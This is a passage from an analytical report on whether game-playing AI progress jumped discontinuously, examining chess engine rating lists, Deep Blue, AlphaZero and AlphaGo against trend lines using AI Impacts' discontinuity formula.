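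The assumption that a stone means the same throughout Wedd's scale has some support. *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, a hobbyist's web page, used a modern Go program to evaluate handicap positions and found that each extra stone was worth a fairly steady 12 to 15 points of territory, so the stones are roughly equal on the board. The scale also needs neighbouring grades to be always one stone apart, which this result doesn't show.

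### How a series can mislead

Grace's comparison of chess rating lists shows that the jumps in a rating history can depend on which list is used. On the SSDF list, all the progress between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008. The CCRL list had one large jump in 2006 and another in 2008. Each list has its own pool of programs, hardware and way of calculating ratings, so a jump that appears on only one list may come from those differences rather than from better chess programs.

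Early Go programs had the opposite problem of belonging to no pool. David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, warned that estimates of their strength are poor because they rarely entered human tournaments and so didn't get ratings. The data improved once programs began playing people regularly on the KGS Go server.

Ratings from self-play need particular care because they can exaggerate the gaps in strength between versions of a program, even when they rank the versions correctly. The versions share the same misjudgements, so one that looks further ahead can exploit the other's mistakes in a way that probably wouldn't work as well against an unrelated opponent. In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson played versions of the chess program BELLE against each other to isolate the effect of speed. Each extra move of lookahead was worth about 200 points until the program reached a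 rating of around 2,000, and less after that. David Levy and Monty Newborn later argued that the history of chess programs matched the 200-point figure. Grace found this implausible, because it would attribute all the progress between 1978 and 1989 to faster hardware and none to better programming.

A change of hardware can look like a change in programming. In 2008 SSDF moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average program gained 120 points, or more than two years of progress at the usual rate. The program Deep Rybka 3 took the lead on the list at the same time, so the SSDF ratings alone can't separate the effects of hardware and programming. Grace could tell that the new program was responsible for part of the jump because lists that hadn't changed their hardware also showed a jump. The KGS data are harder to correct because programmers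 could use any computers and tended to bring better ones to the more important tournaments.

Steady progress can also look uneven if the measurements are few or coarse. The Ing Cup, a Go contest for programs that ran until 2000, let each winner challenge young human players for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. The smallest handicap at which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, then didn't change during another three. Over the whole period, programs improved by slightly less than a stone a year. But the recorded handicap could only move in steps of two stones, so even smooth progress would have appeared as long pauses and sudden advances.

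Scores can also *saturate*, meaning they reach a limit and stop registering improvement. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0, and a far stronger program would have got the same score. Ratings are less prone to this because a program can always face tougher opponents, but chess ratings probably have a limit too.

### Whether a straight line means steady progress

Even if a rating series has none of these faults, people can disagree about what its shape means. In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten discussed a graph of computer chess ratings on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power had doubled about every 18 months and algorithms had improved in a similar way. Felten concluded that exponential growth in the inputs had produced only linear growth in chess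 skill. He used this to argue against an "intelligence explosion", in which machines would design ever better machines at an accelerating pace.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had considered the same pattern in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). As computing power grows exponentially, the number of moves ahead that an unchanged chess program can search grows linearly, which seems to raise its Elo linearly. But Yudkowsky also listed processes with quite different curves, such as world economic output, and argued that no single law of returns covers them all.

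Some of Felten's readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Felten replied four days after the first post, in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, by describing an alternative scale called "ExpElo". It replaces each Elo rating R with an exponential of it, for example X = 10^(R/400). Player A's expected score against player B is then

E = X_A/(X_A + X_B)

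This is the ordinary Elo formula rewritten with ratios instead of differences, so the two scales give identical predictions. A program that gains 50 Elo points a year multiplies its ExpElo by about 1.33 every year. Over thirty years, its Elo rises by 1,500 points and its ExpElo grows more than 5,600-fold. Felten acknowledged that there is no mathematical reason to prefer either scale, and that changing the units can turn a straight line into an exponential curve, or the reverse.

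Felten still thought Elo was the more natural choice. Chess officials adopted it long before anyone was arguing about the pace of AI, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes that each span 200 points. A reader, Sami Liedes, replied that we really have only an order from worst to best, so any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess", but not for tasks with an obvious measure, such as the share of images that a program labels wrongly.

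Liedes's objection goes slightly too far, because Elo ratings predict scores as well as rank players. If the best program gains 50 points every year, each year's program should score about 57% against its predecessor, whichever scale we use. Progress is steady in that sense, but game results can't show whether each year also adds the same amount of chess understanding.

Felten also expected the line to flatten soon, because no program can play better than perfectly. He reckoned that a player who makes a mistake on 1% of moves would get through about half of all 50-move games without one, and would draw those games against a perfect opponent. Even if the player lost all the others, it would score 25%, which puts its rating no more than about 200 points below perfect play. The chess researcher Ken Regan had used programs' error rates to estimate that perfect play would rate around 3,600, and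 the best program on Felten's graph was already at about 3,400.

The limit is uncertain. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts it at around 4,000, arguing that a strong enough player can always force a draw. At 50 points a year, the two estimates are eight years of progress apart. If Regan's figure is right, even a perfect program could have gained only 200 points over the best one on Felten's graph, or four years of progress. A rating series close to its limit can't show a large jump, however strong the new program is.

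### The discontinuity formula

AI Impacts measures a jump by asking how long the same progress would have taken at the old rate:

discontinuity = (new value − last value)/previous yearly rate − years elapsed

In its worked example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the earlier trend was a rise of two units a year. A new development then reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The formula gives zero whenever a new record falls on the old trend, even if the gap between records was long or a century passed with no progress before a sudden catch-up.

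AI Impacts calculates the previous rate as the average between the first and last points of whatever period the researcher chooses as the trend, rather than fitting a line through all the points. It requires at least two earlier points and leaves out cases where it suspects earlier records are missing. After one surprising point it normally keeps the old rate, but after two in a row it starts a new, faster trend.

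AI Impacts reports only jumps of at least ten years, and calls those of at least a hundred years "large". It also calls a jump *robust* if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. If the earlier points are few or widely scattered, the next one will often miss any line drawn through them, so a miss is not surprising.

Ten years is a demanding threshold for a game. With chess programs gaining 50 points a year, a new program would have to be 550 points stronger than the best of the year before, enough to score about 96% against it. A program 300 points stronger would score 85% and probably astonish everyone who played it, but it would be a discontinuity of only five years. Something unusual can therefore happen without a ten-year discontinuity, so it is better to report the number of years than only whether a result passed the threshold.

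### How the trend line changes the answer

The formula's result depends heavily on the rate we put into it. If the trend in AI Impacts' example had been four units a year instead of two, the discontinuity would have been 45 years instead of 95. Starting the trend at a different date can easily change the rate by that much.

The shape of the trend line can matter even more. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. There is no full record of the largest ships, so AI Impacts used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a vertical line (here, in the late 1860s), and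 the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

For land speed records, the number of jumps depends on a different choice, whether to fit one straight line to the history or several. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no jump of ten years or more with one line, but four with several, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the pace of progress rose abruptly from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. That change counts as a jump when measured against a line through only the recent, slower years, but not when measured against the long-run average.

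The choice between Elo and ExpElo can have the same effect. If the best program rises steadily from 1,500 to 2,000 Elo over ten years, and a new one reaches 2,300 a year later, the gain of 300 points equals six years of progress at 50 points a year. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a discontinuity of five years. An exponential trend in ExpElo gives the same answer, but a straight line through the ExpElo values, using their average rise over the ten years, gives 48 years. The extra 43 years come entirely from fitting a straight line to exponential growth.

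AI Impacts limits this freedom by assuming that trends are linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, and by preferring exponential when an upward curve is ambiguous. These rules would give five years in the Elo example. They still require judgement, and a jump that appears under several reasonable trend lines is much better evidence than one that appears under only one.

### How common jumps are

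AI Impacts applied the method to 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from bridge spans to explosives. It counted trends, jumps and events separately because one event can cause jumps in several related trends.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends with such a jump (out of 38) | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events behind them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

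The ten events in the last column include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the Pyramid of Djoser. Two of the 38 trends were in AI, one for chess and one for image recognition, and neither had a jump of ten years.

More than half of the trends had a jump of at least ten years, but AI Impacts chose them by looking for jumps. It collected about ninety suggestions by asking people online, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs, then investigated the ones that looked promising and had usable data. Trends chosen this way should contain more jumps than a random sample, so AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The bound is loose partly because AI Impacts studied some trends for only a short part of their history and may have missed jumps outside it.

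The figure for games may be lower still. AI Impacts distinguished single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well the product does its main job. Thirteen of the 16 trends in product features had a jump of at least ten years, compared with two of the six trends in product performance. Neither of those two had a large jump. A game rating seems closer to a measure of performance, since the program's whole purpose is to win, but six trends are too few to give a reliable rate.

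Jumps also tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. It is still a good reason to continue a rating series for several years after a celebrated match, because one high rating doesn't show whether the gain was a one-off or the start of faster progress.

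The four games have the same selection problem as AI Impacts' sample. People remember these matches because they seemed like leaps, so even a large jump in one of them would be poor evidence of how often AI progress jumps in general.

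## Chess: four decades of engine ratings

Chess has the longest rating record of the four games. The Swedish association SSDF rated chess programs from 1984 to the end of 2023. That period includes the game's two famous breakthroughs, Deep Blue's victory in 1997 and AlphaZero's in 2017, when the DeepMind program taught itself chess and beat one of the strongest existing programs. SSDF never rated either machine, so we have to estimate their strength by other means.

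### Steady progress on the Swedish list

The top program on the SSDF list was rated 1,631 at the end of 1984 and 3,586 at the end of 2023. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, assuming a straight-line trend in Elo. AI Impacts took the ratings from a secondary table and didn't verify them. The series doesn't fall in 2000, when SSDF lowered its ratings by 100 points, so whoever compiled it presumably adjusted the earlier figures.

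Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2,902 in June 2006, and the best program in July 2020 had 3,558. Based on these two ratings alone, engines gained 656 points in 14 years, or roughly 47 points a year, which is close to the pace of earlier decades.

| Period | Leader's rating at year-end, start and finish | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1995 | 1,827 to 2,306 | 479 | 48 |
| 1995–2005 | 2,306 to 2,808 | 502 | 50 |
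| 2005–2015 | 2,808 to 3,334 | 526 | 53 |
| 2015–2023 | 3,334 to 3,586 | 252 | 32 |

Only the last eight years look clearly slower. Yearly gains varied much more than these averages. The leading engine's rating rose by 17 points in the two years to the end of 2005, by 303 in 2008 alone, and by three in the next five years.

The 2008 jump is the largest in the series. The leader had 2,935 points at the end of 2007, and a year later Deep Rybka 3 had 3,238. At the average rate since 1984, nearly 57 points a year, that 303-point gain would have taken 5.3 years. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a discontinuity of just over four years, which agrees with AI Impacts' figure. Starting the trend in a later year never raises the discontinuity to ten years. Even a trend based on 2006 and 2007 alone, when the leader gained 33 points, gives about eight. SSDF also switched to faster computers in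 2008, and if we subtract the 120 points that the average program gained at the time, Rybka was about two years ahead.

Progress didn't speed up afterwards. If the trend from 1984 to 2007 had continued, the leader would have had about 3,275 points at the end of 2013. The actual figure was 3,241, so the lead over the old trend that Rybka had opened up was gone. This is partly because SSDF's leaders ran on the same type of computer from 2008 to 2016, which kept the later programs' ratings lower. Few people outside computer chess have heard of Rybka, although it was responsible for much of the biggest jump on the list.

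### How strong Deep Blue was

Deep Blue grew out of Deep Thought, a machine that Feng-hsiung Hsu and other students built at Carnegie Mellon University. In November 1988 Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen and tied for first place in a tournament in California. It performed there at a rating of 2,745 on the US federation's scale, while the leader on the SSDF list that year was rated 1,993. The 2,745 figure comes from one good tournament and probably overstates the machine's strength, since Kasparov beat it in both games of a match in October 1989.

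Kasparov played three versions of the machine in under eight years, so his scores are useful for comparing them. The last column uses the Elo formula to convert each score into a rating gap.

| Date | Machine | Points scored against Kasparov | Implied strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1989 | Deep Thought | 0 out of 2 | No finite estimate |
| February 1996 | Deep Blue | 2 out of 6 | 120 points below Kasparov |
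| May 1997 | Deep Blue, heavily upgraded | 3½ out of 6 | 58 points above Kasparov |

Kasparov's rating was around 2,800 at the time, so Deep Blue's estimated rating was about 2,680 in 1996 and 2,860 in 1997, a gain of nearly 180 points in 15 months. At the usual 50 points a year, that would be a discontinuity of a little over two years' progress.

Six games can't support such a precise figure, though. Two exactly equal players who draw half their games, as Kasparov and Deep Blue did in 1997, would each win about 39% of six-game matches and tie the other 22%. A machine 100 points weaker than Kasparov would still win about one match in twelve. If Deep Blue had lost just one of the three games it drew, the match would have ended 3–3. The result is good evidence that Deep Blue played at about Kasparov's level by 1997, but weak evidence that it was the better player.

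Deep Blue looks much more exceptional on the SSDF graph. The best program on the list at the end of 1996 had 2,337 points, more than 500 below the estimate for Deep Blue five months later. That is a discontinuity of eight to eleven years, and whether it meets AI Impacts' threshold depends on whether the trend starts in 1984 or 1985. The list's leaders didn't reach Deep Blue's estimated level until 2006.

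But the list covers only programs on ordinary computers. The strongest machine of any kind in 1996 was probably the earlier version of Deep Blue, which had already won a game against Kasparov. Including that version and Deep Thought in the series reduces the jump from around ten years to about two.

### When machines overtook people

AI Impacts has published two dates for when chess programs became superhuman. *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the 1997 match as that point. A later page gives 2006, based on Rybka 1.2's rating.

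The two dates come from different tests. In 1997, the year David Levy had predicted, a machine beat the reigning champion in a match under standard tournament conditions for the first time. It is easier to win a match or a game than to have the higher rating. The commercial program ChessGenius beat Kasparov in a fast game in 1994, though a version of it had led the SSDF rating list the year before with only 2,235 points.

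The rating test gives a later date. Magnus Carlsen's human record of 2,882, set in 2014, doesn't change that date because it is 20 points below Rybka's rating in 2006.

Other matches between people and machines fit the ratings quite well. In 2002 and 2003, top players drew all three matches against programs running on commercially available computers. SSDF's leaders were rated between about 2,760 and 2,790 in those years, slightly below the best human players, so we would expect close matches. Computers won decisively in 2005 and again in 2006, the second time against the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. There have been no major matches since. 2006 is therefore the better date for when programs that anyone could buy overtook the best players.

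The choice of end date also affects estimates of how long machines took to cross the human range. AI Impacts estimates that they took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play, from 1957 to 2006. With 1997 as the end date, it would be 40 years.

The starting point is less certain. AI Impacts took it from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec that shows a machine at about 800 points in 1957, roughly the level of a human beginner. Moravec seems to have given no source for the figure. Another unsourced graph, by L. Stephen Coles, shows a machine above 1,000 points in about 1950, seven years before Bernstein's program. AI Impacts considered Moravec's graph more reliable. If 800 is about right, the best machines gained roughly 31 points a year between 1957 and 1984, somewhat slower than the pace on the SSDF list.

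The rise from grandmaster level to the top human rating took much less time than the earlier climb. The leaders on the SSDF list passed 2,500, the rating a player needs to become a grandmaster, in 1999. Seven years later they passed the highest human rating in history, still gaining about 50 points a year. Someone who began following computer chess when engines first challenged grandmasters would have seen people go from clear favourites to having almost no chance of winning in less than a decade.

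The human champions were soon far behind. In August 2014 Stockfish, a free program written by volunteers, beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world, in a four-game match. Nakamura had help from an older version of Rybka in two games and an extra pawn in the other two. A few years later, the release notes for Stockfish 11 estimated that the program could match the human champion with a thousandth of the thinking time.

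### AlphaZero

DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how the program started with only the rules and played random moves at first. Within 24 hours of self-play, it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish 8, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. In *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, Chess.com wrote "Sorry humans, you had a good run" and said that AlphaZero had "obliterated" Stockfish after taking only four hours to learn the game.

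AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28–0 with 72 draws, a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. At the trend of 47 points a year, engines would take just over two years to gain 100 points. The version of Stockfish was already about a year old, so AlphaZero was about one year ahead of the trend. In another 1,200 games, which started from 12 popular openings, AlphaZero scored 61%, a lead of 78 points.

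Some chess programmers thought even this was too generous, because the conditions had held Stockfish back. According to settings reproduced on the blog Chess for All Ages (2018), Stockfish ran 64 search threads (parallel streams of calculation) and had one gigabyte of memory for its hash, a table of positions it had already examined. Both programs had one minute per move. Critics also complained that Stockfish had no opening book, a library of good opening moves, and no endgame tablebases, which give perfect play once only a few pieces remain.

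Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the result "not particularly meaningful" in a Chess.com statement that forum user Pineta copied into *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. His main complaint was the fixed minute per move, which made useless the extensive work Stockfish's programmers had put into programming it to spend extra time on critical positions. Romstad also said that Stockfish had far more search threads than anyone had properly tested. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) carried the same objection to the time limit, pointing out that players in most competitions get a fixed amount of time for the whole game and divide it as they like.

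In *AlphaZero Chess test*, the forum user fastgm tested the complaint about memory by playing Stockfish 8 with 16 gigabytes of hash memory against the same program with half a gigabyte, at a minute a move. The version with more won three games, lost one and drew 96, a lead of about seven rating points. Another forum member objected that half a gigabyte was still relatively more than AlphaZero's opponent had, because the test computer was slower and so filled its memory less quickly. Even so, memory seems unlikely to explain much of a 100-point gap.

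DeepMind answered most of the objections with a new match. AlphaZero and Stockfish played 1,000 games in early 2018, and each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. According to ChessBase, Stockfish now had 32 gigabytes of hash, endgame tablebases and one processor core for each of its 44 threads. DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. AlphaZero also won shorter matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book.

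The remaining 839 games were draws, so AlphaZero scored 57.45%, which corresponds to a lead of only 52 rating points. ChessBase gives the lead as 104 points, exactly double what the score implies. A 52-point lead over a program that was more than a year old matches the long-run trend almost exactly.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish decisively, with 155 wins and six losses, or 96% of the games that had a winner. Its Elo lead was still modest because the two programs drew five games out of six. According to Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), AlphaZero also stayed well ahead when Stockfish had ten times as long to think, and Stockfish began to outscore it only with 30 times as long.

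AI Impacts read a rating of just under 3,500 for AlphaZero from a small, unclearly labelled graph in the 2017 paper. SSDF's leader had 3,406 points at the end of 2017 and 3,502 a year later, so this would also put AlphaZero about a year ahead. We shouldn't rely on this comparison too much, because SSDF didn't produce the graph. The ratings in a similar graph in Silver and colleagues' 2018 paper on the new match come from games at one second per move.

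Stockfish soon caught up. Its developers rated version 11, released in January 2020, 150 points above the version that lost to AlphaZero. That is again nearly 50 points a year, and more than AlphaZero's lead in either match, although the developers measured the gain against different opponents.

AlphaZero never entered a public tournament, but volunteers used its method to build Leela Chess Zero (Lc0). In 2019 Lc0 beat Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main competition for chess programs. It beat Stockfish again in a 2020 final. Stockfish's developers then added a neural network of their own, and Stockfish has won every final since mid-2020.

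AlphaZero changed how people build chess programs but didn't move the best rating far from its trend. Most surprisingly, it needed no human chess knowledge and only a few hours of training. A graph of the best rating can't show this because it records only how well the top program plays.

### The ratings in 2026

In SSDF's last year, a new version of Lc0 became the first program to pass 3,600, with 3,610 points after 297 games, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). The year-end figure of 3,586 is for an older version.

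Several other groups and individuals still test programs. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives ratings for shuffled variants of chess, such as Fischer random, in which the pieces start in a random order. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026) reports on another long-running list, and Chessdom's *New record* covers TCEC's list. The tester Pohl (2026) follows successive versions of Stockfish.

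| List | Date | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEGT, 40/20 | February 2026 | Stockfish 18 on one processor (in fourth place) | 3,612 |
| CCRL, 40 moves in 15 minutes | November 2026 | Stockfish (first among programs without a graphics chip) | About 3,650 |
| TCEC | April 2025 | Stockfish (first) | 3,707 |
| CCRL, Chess324 (partly shuffled pieces) | September 2026 | Stockfish 18 (first) | 3,829 |
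| Pohl | December 2026 | Stockfish 19 (latest full release) | 3,905 |
| CCRL, Fischer random | September 2026 | Reckless 0.9.0 (first) | 4,101 |

Ratings from different lists can't be combined into one record. Stockfish 18 is rated 3,612 on the CEGT list, 3,875 on Pohl's and 4,093 on CCRL's Fischer random list. The 481-point gap between the lowest and highest equals about ten years of progress at the usual rate. Continuing the SSDF series with the wrong list could therefore add a jump of that size even if no program had improved.

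The overall level of each list is now largely a convention, because people play too few games against these programs to fix it. Pohl sets Stockfish 19 at 3,905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because the numbers no longer correspond to human ratings. Friedel's prediction that nothing will ever exceed about 4,000 points is hard to test for the same reason. Sixteen programs are already above 4,000 on the Fischer random list, but that is little evidence of how they would rate in ordinary chess on a human scale.

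The openings also matter. Pohl starts games from positions chosen to reduce draws. Of the 39,000 games on his list, 63% were still draws, White won 36.5%, and Black won only 41 games. Lists that use more balanced openings will probably show smaller rating gaps between the same programs.

Comparisons within a single list are safer. Stockfish gained 94 points on Pohl's list between June 2023 and September 2026, or about 30 a year, and 185 on TCEC's between February 2021 and April 2025, or about 45 a year. The release notes for Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 19 report gains of up to 46 and 44 points over the previous major version, or up to 90 points in two years, while Pohl found 59 over the same period. SSDF's leaders gained only 13 points between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023, so SSDF's testing methods probably explain part of the slowdown at the end of that series. The best chess programs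 are still improving by roughly 30 to 45 points a year, a little more slowly than in the decade of Deep Blue.

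## Go: how far AlphaGo stood above the trend

Go has no long rating list like the Swedish one for chess. The available evidence is scattered exhibition games, many of them with handicaps, and the ranks that programs earned on the KGS server. AlphaGo was undoubtedly much stronger than other programs, but it is harder to establish how many years ahead of the trend it was. Reasonable methods give answers from less than zero to about fourteen years.

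### From beginner to strong amateur

Albert Zobrist's 1968 program was probably the first to play Go, and it could barely beat a beginner, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The table shows some later wins from Nick Wedd's list at computer-go.info, rated on his scale, which subtracts the handicap's value from the human player's grade.

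| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap stones | Level of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 | Goliath | Three young amateur 5 dans | 17 | Between 12 and 13 kyu |
| November 1997 | HandTalk | Three trainee professionals | 11 | Between 5 and 6 kyu |
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, professional 8 dan | 9 | About 1 kyu |
| July 2010 | MoGoTW | Catalin Taranu, professional 5 dan | 7 | About 1 dan |
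| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, professional 6 dan | 5 | 3½ dan |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, professional 9 dan | 4 | 5½ dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, professional 2 dan | None | 6⅔ dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, professional 9 dan | None | 9 dan |

Progress was uneven long before AlphaGo. HandTalk's win in 1997 was about seven stones better than Goliath's six years earlier. The next prize required winning with nine stones, and the leading programs lost all nine games they played for it from 1998 to 2000. Processor speed kept doubling every two years, but the British Go Association explains that the best Go programs of the time couldn't make much use of the extra power.

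In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári published the algorithm that became known as Monte Carlo tree search. It uses the results of earlier random games to decide which moves to test with more games, so a faster computer can play better. Two years later MoGo, a French program running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat Kim with a nine-stone handicap. Crazy Stone beat a 4-dan professional with eight stones in September 2008 and with seven in December, on an ordinary eight-core computer.

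Programs also rose quickly through the ranks on KGS. Zen became the first program to hold 3 dan there in August 2010, and by June 2011 both Crazy Stone and Zen had reached 5 dan, according to the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011). A version of Zen that played at 15 seconds a move reached 6 dan in March 2012, according to *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (yoyoma, 2012). A version that took more time per move had reached 5 dan that January, about half a year after the fast version did.

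### Why one win gives only a minimum

A win suggests that a program was at least roughly as strong as the level of the game, but doesn't show how much stronger. Kim's loss puts MoGo at about 1 kyu by Wedd's rules, but Kim judged it to be 2 or 3 dan. He gave it seven stones the following month and won twice, so it was unlikely to be far above 2 dan.

The 2010 entry in the table is also too low. In February 2009, MoGo won one of four games with seven stones against a 9-dan professional, which implies a rank of 2½ dan, and Zen held 3 dan on KGS within weeks of Taranu's loss. Part of the apparent rise of more than four stones between July 2010 and March 2012 therefore appears only because the first test was easy. Zen's KGS rank rose by three grades in about the same period.

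AlphaGo's five formal games against Fan Hui set no upper limit on its level, because it won them all and only a loss can set one. If we count the two informal games it lost, Wedd's rules make a level above 7⅔ dan slightly improbable. However, his list leaves those games out, and both sides had little time to think in them.

Even the minimum can be too high. *Human vs. Computer Go* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that people usually play one or two levels below their normal strength when they first meet a new program, because they use some moves to probe it. The British Go Association also doubts that professionals always took exhibition games seriously. Both effects would make the programs look stronger than they were.

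### The slow years after 2012

Takemiya lost to Zen after giving it a handicap of five stones, and lost again after giving it four. "I had no idea that computer go had come this far," he said. Three days earlier, yoyoma had asked other Go players how long it would take a program to hold 7 dan on KGS. Of the 27 who voted, 22 said less than two years. Zen reached 7 dan on 28 January 2016, after nearly four years, which fell within the three-to-five-year option that nobody had chosen.

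Programs made no clear progress against top professionals in that time. Programs given four stones beat 9-dan professionals in 2013, 2014 and 2015, but Zen had already done so in 2012. In March 2015 Cho Chikun lost to DolBaram, which had a four-stone handicap, and beat Crazy Stone, which had three. Lee and colleagues call this the "four-stone handicap barrier". This handicap puts the best programs before AlphaGo somewhere between 5½ and 6½ dan.

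One apparent exception is a game from June 2013, which the British Go Association's history describes as a win by Zen over "another top professional" with three stones. Wedd's list identifies the opponent as Takuto Ooomote and gives only a rank of 9 dan on the online server Tygem. That isn't a professional grade, so the game is weak evidence that the barrier had fallen.

Results against amateurs were slightly better. Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan who had won the German championship eleven times, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015 without giving a handicap. Each program's single win was by a point and a half. Those wins were against a 6 dan, half a stone above the level Zen had shown against Takemiya, so progress had slowed a great deal but may not have stopped.

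### AlphaGo's strength in October 2015

The paper that introduced AlphaGo gave Elo ratings, which Lee and colleagues quote as 3,140 for the version that ran on many computers, 2,890 for the single-machine version and 2,908 for Fan Hui. The larger version's 232-point lead over Fan Hui gives it an expected score of 79%, and it won 8 of their 10 games. The single-machine version was rated about equal to him.

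Against other programs, the single-machine version looked far stronger. It won 494 of 495 games (99.8%) against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GnuGo, which corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 points over the average opponent. That figure is imprecise because it depends on a single loss, and a second would have reduced it to about 960.

Handicap games allow a rough conversion from rating points to stones. AlphaGo gave four stones and still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen, according to yoyoma. Those scores correspond to leads of 210 and 315 points. If AlphaGo's lead without a handicap was about 1,080 points, then the four stones, which Wedd counts as 3½, reduced that lead by between 760 and 870 points, or around 230 points a stone. On this basis AlphaGo was at least 4½ stones stronger than either program.

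These results are inconsistent. If Zen and Crazy Stone were at 5½ dan, the single-machine AlphaGo was at about 10 dan and should have beaten every human professional. But its rating was slightly below that of Fan Hui, who is at 6⅔ dan on Wedd's scale.

Some of the difference may come from the copies of Zen and Crazy Stone that DeepMind used. Yoyoma guessed that they played at about 5 dan on the KGS scale, a grade below Zen's best. Professionals may also have played below their strength against Zen, which would make 5½ dan too high. The older programs shared a method, so AlphaGo may have beaten all of them by exploiting the same weaknesses, which a human professional wouldn't have had.

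The games against Fan Hui are the better guide to AlphaGo's level against people. Adding one stone for the 232-point lead puts the October version at about 7⅔ dan. DeepMind's engineers agreed that this version would have lost to Lee. Their judgment fits that estimate and rules out 10 dan.

### The jump in years

AI Impacts did not include Go among its 38 trends, but its formula works here. The last clear record before AlphaGo was Zen's four-stone win in March 2012, at 5½ dan. We then need the rate of progress before AlphaGo, for which there are at least three reasonable choices:

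- From HandTalk in 1997 to Zen in 2012, programs gained ten stones in a little over 14 years, or 0.7 a year.
- From MoGo's win in August 2008 to Zen's in March 2012, they gained about 1.5 stones a year.
- After March 2012, Zen took almost four years to rise one grade on KGS, or 0.26 a year. KGS has to supply this rate because games against professionals show no gain at all, and the formula can't divide by zero.

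AlphaGo's win over Lee, for example, put it at 9 dan, 3½ stones above Zen's record. At 0.7 stones a year, that gain would have taken five years. It took four, so AlphaGo was one year ahead. The table repeats this calculation for each rate and for several estimates of AlphaGo's level, with results rounded to the nearest half-year. A minus sign means AlphaGo was behind the trend.

| Evidence for AlphaGo's level | Level | Years ahead, 1997–2012 trend | Years ahead, 2008–2012 trend | Years ahead, trend after 2012 |
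|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015, win over Fan Hui | 6⅔ dan | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| October 2015, adding the Elo lead over Fan Hui | 7⅔ dan | −½ | −2 | 5 |
| October 2015, games against other programs | About 10 dan | 3 | −½ | 14 |
| March 2016, win over Lee | 9 dan | 1 | −1½ | 9½ |
| March 2016, adding one stone for the 4–1 score | About 10 dan | 2½ | −1 | 13½ |

How far AlphaGo stood above the trend depends more on the choice of trend than on the estimate of AlphaGo's strength. The fastest of the three rates is almost six times the slowest, and all three come from the same few programs. If programs had kept improving at their 2008 to 2012 pace, they would have reached 9 dan in the summer of 2014, before AlphaGo did. The slower pace after 2012 would have got them there in about 2025.

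The 2008–2012 rate is probably too high, because MoGo was stronger in 2008 than its nine-stone win implies. The rate after 2012 is based on a single step between two server ranks, which Zen completed three months after AlphaGo's games with Fan Hui. The long-run rate depends least on any one game, and it puts the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee one to two and a half years ahead of the trend.

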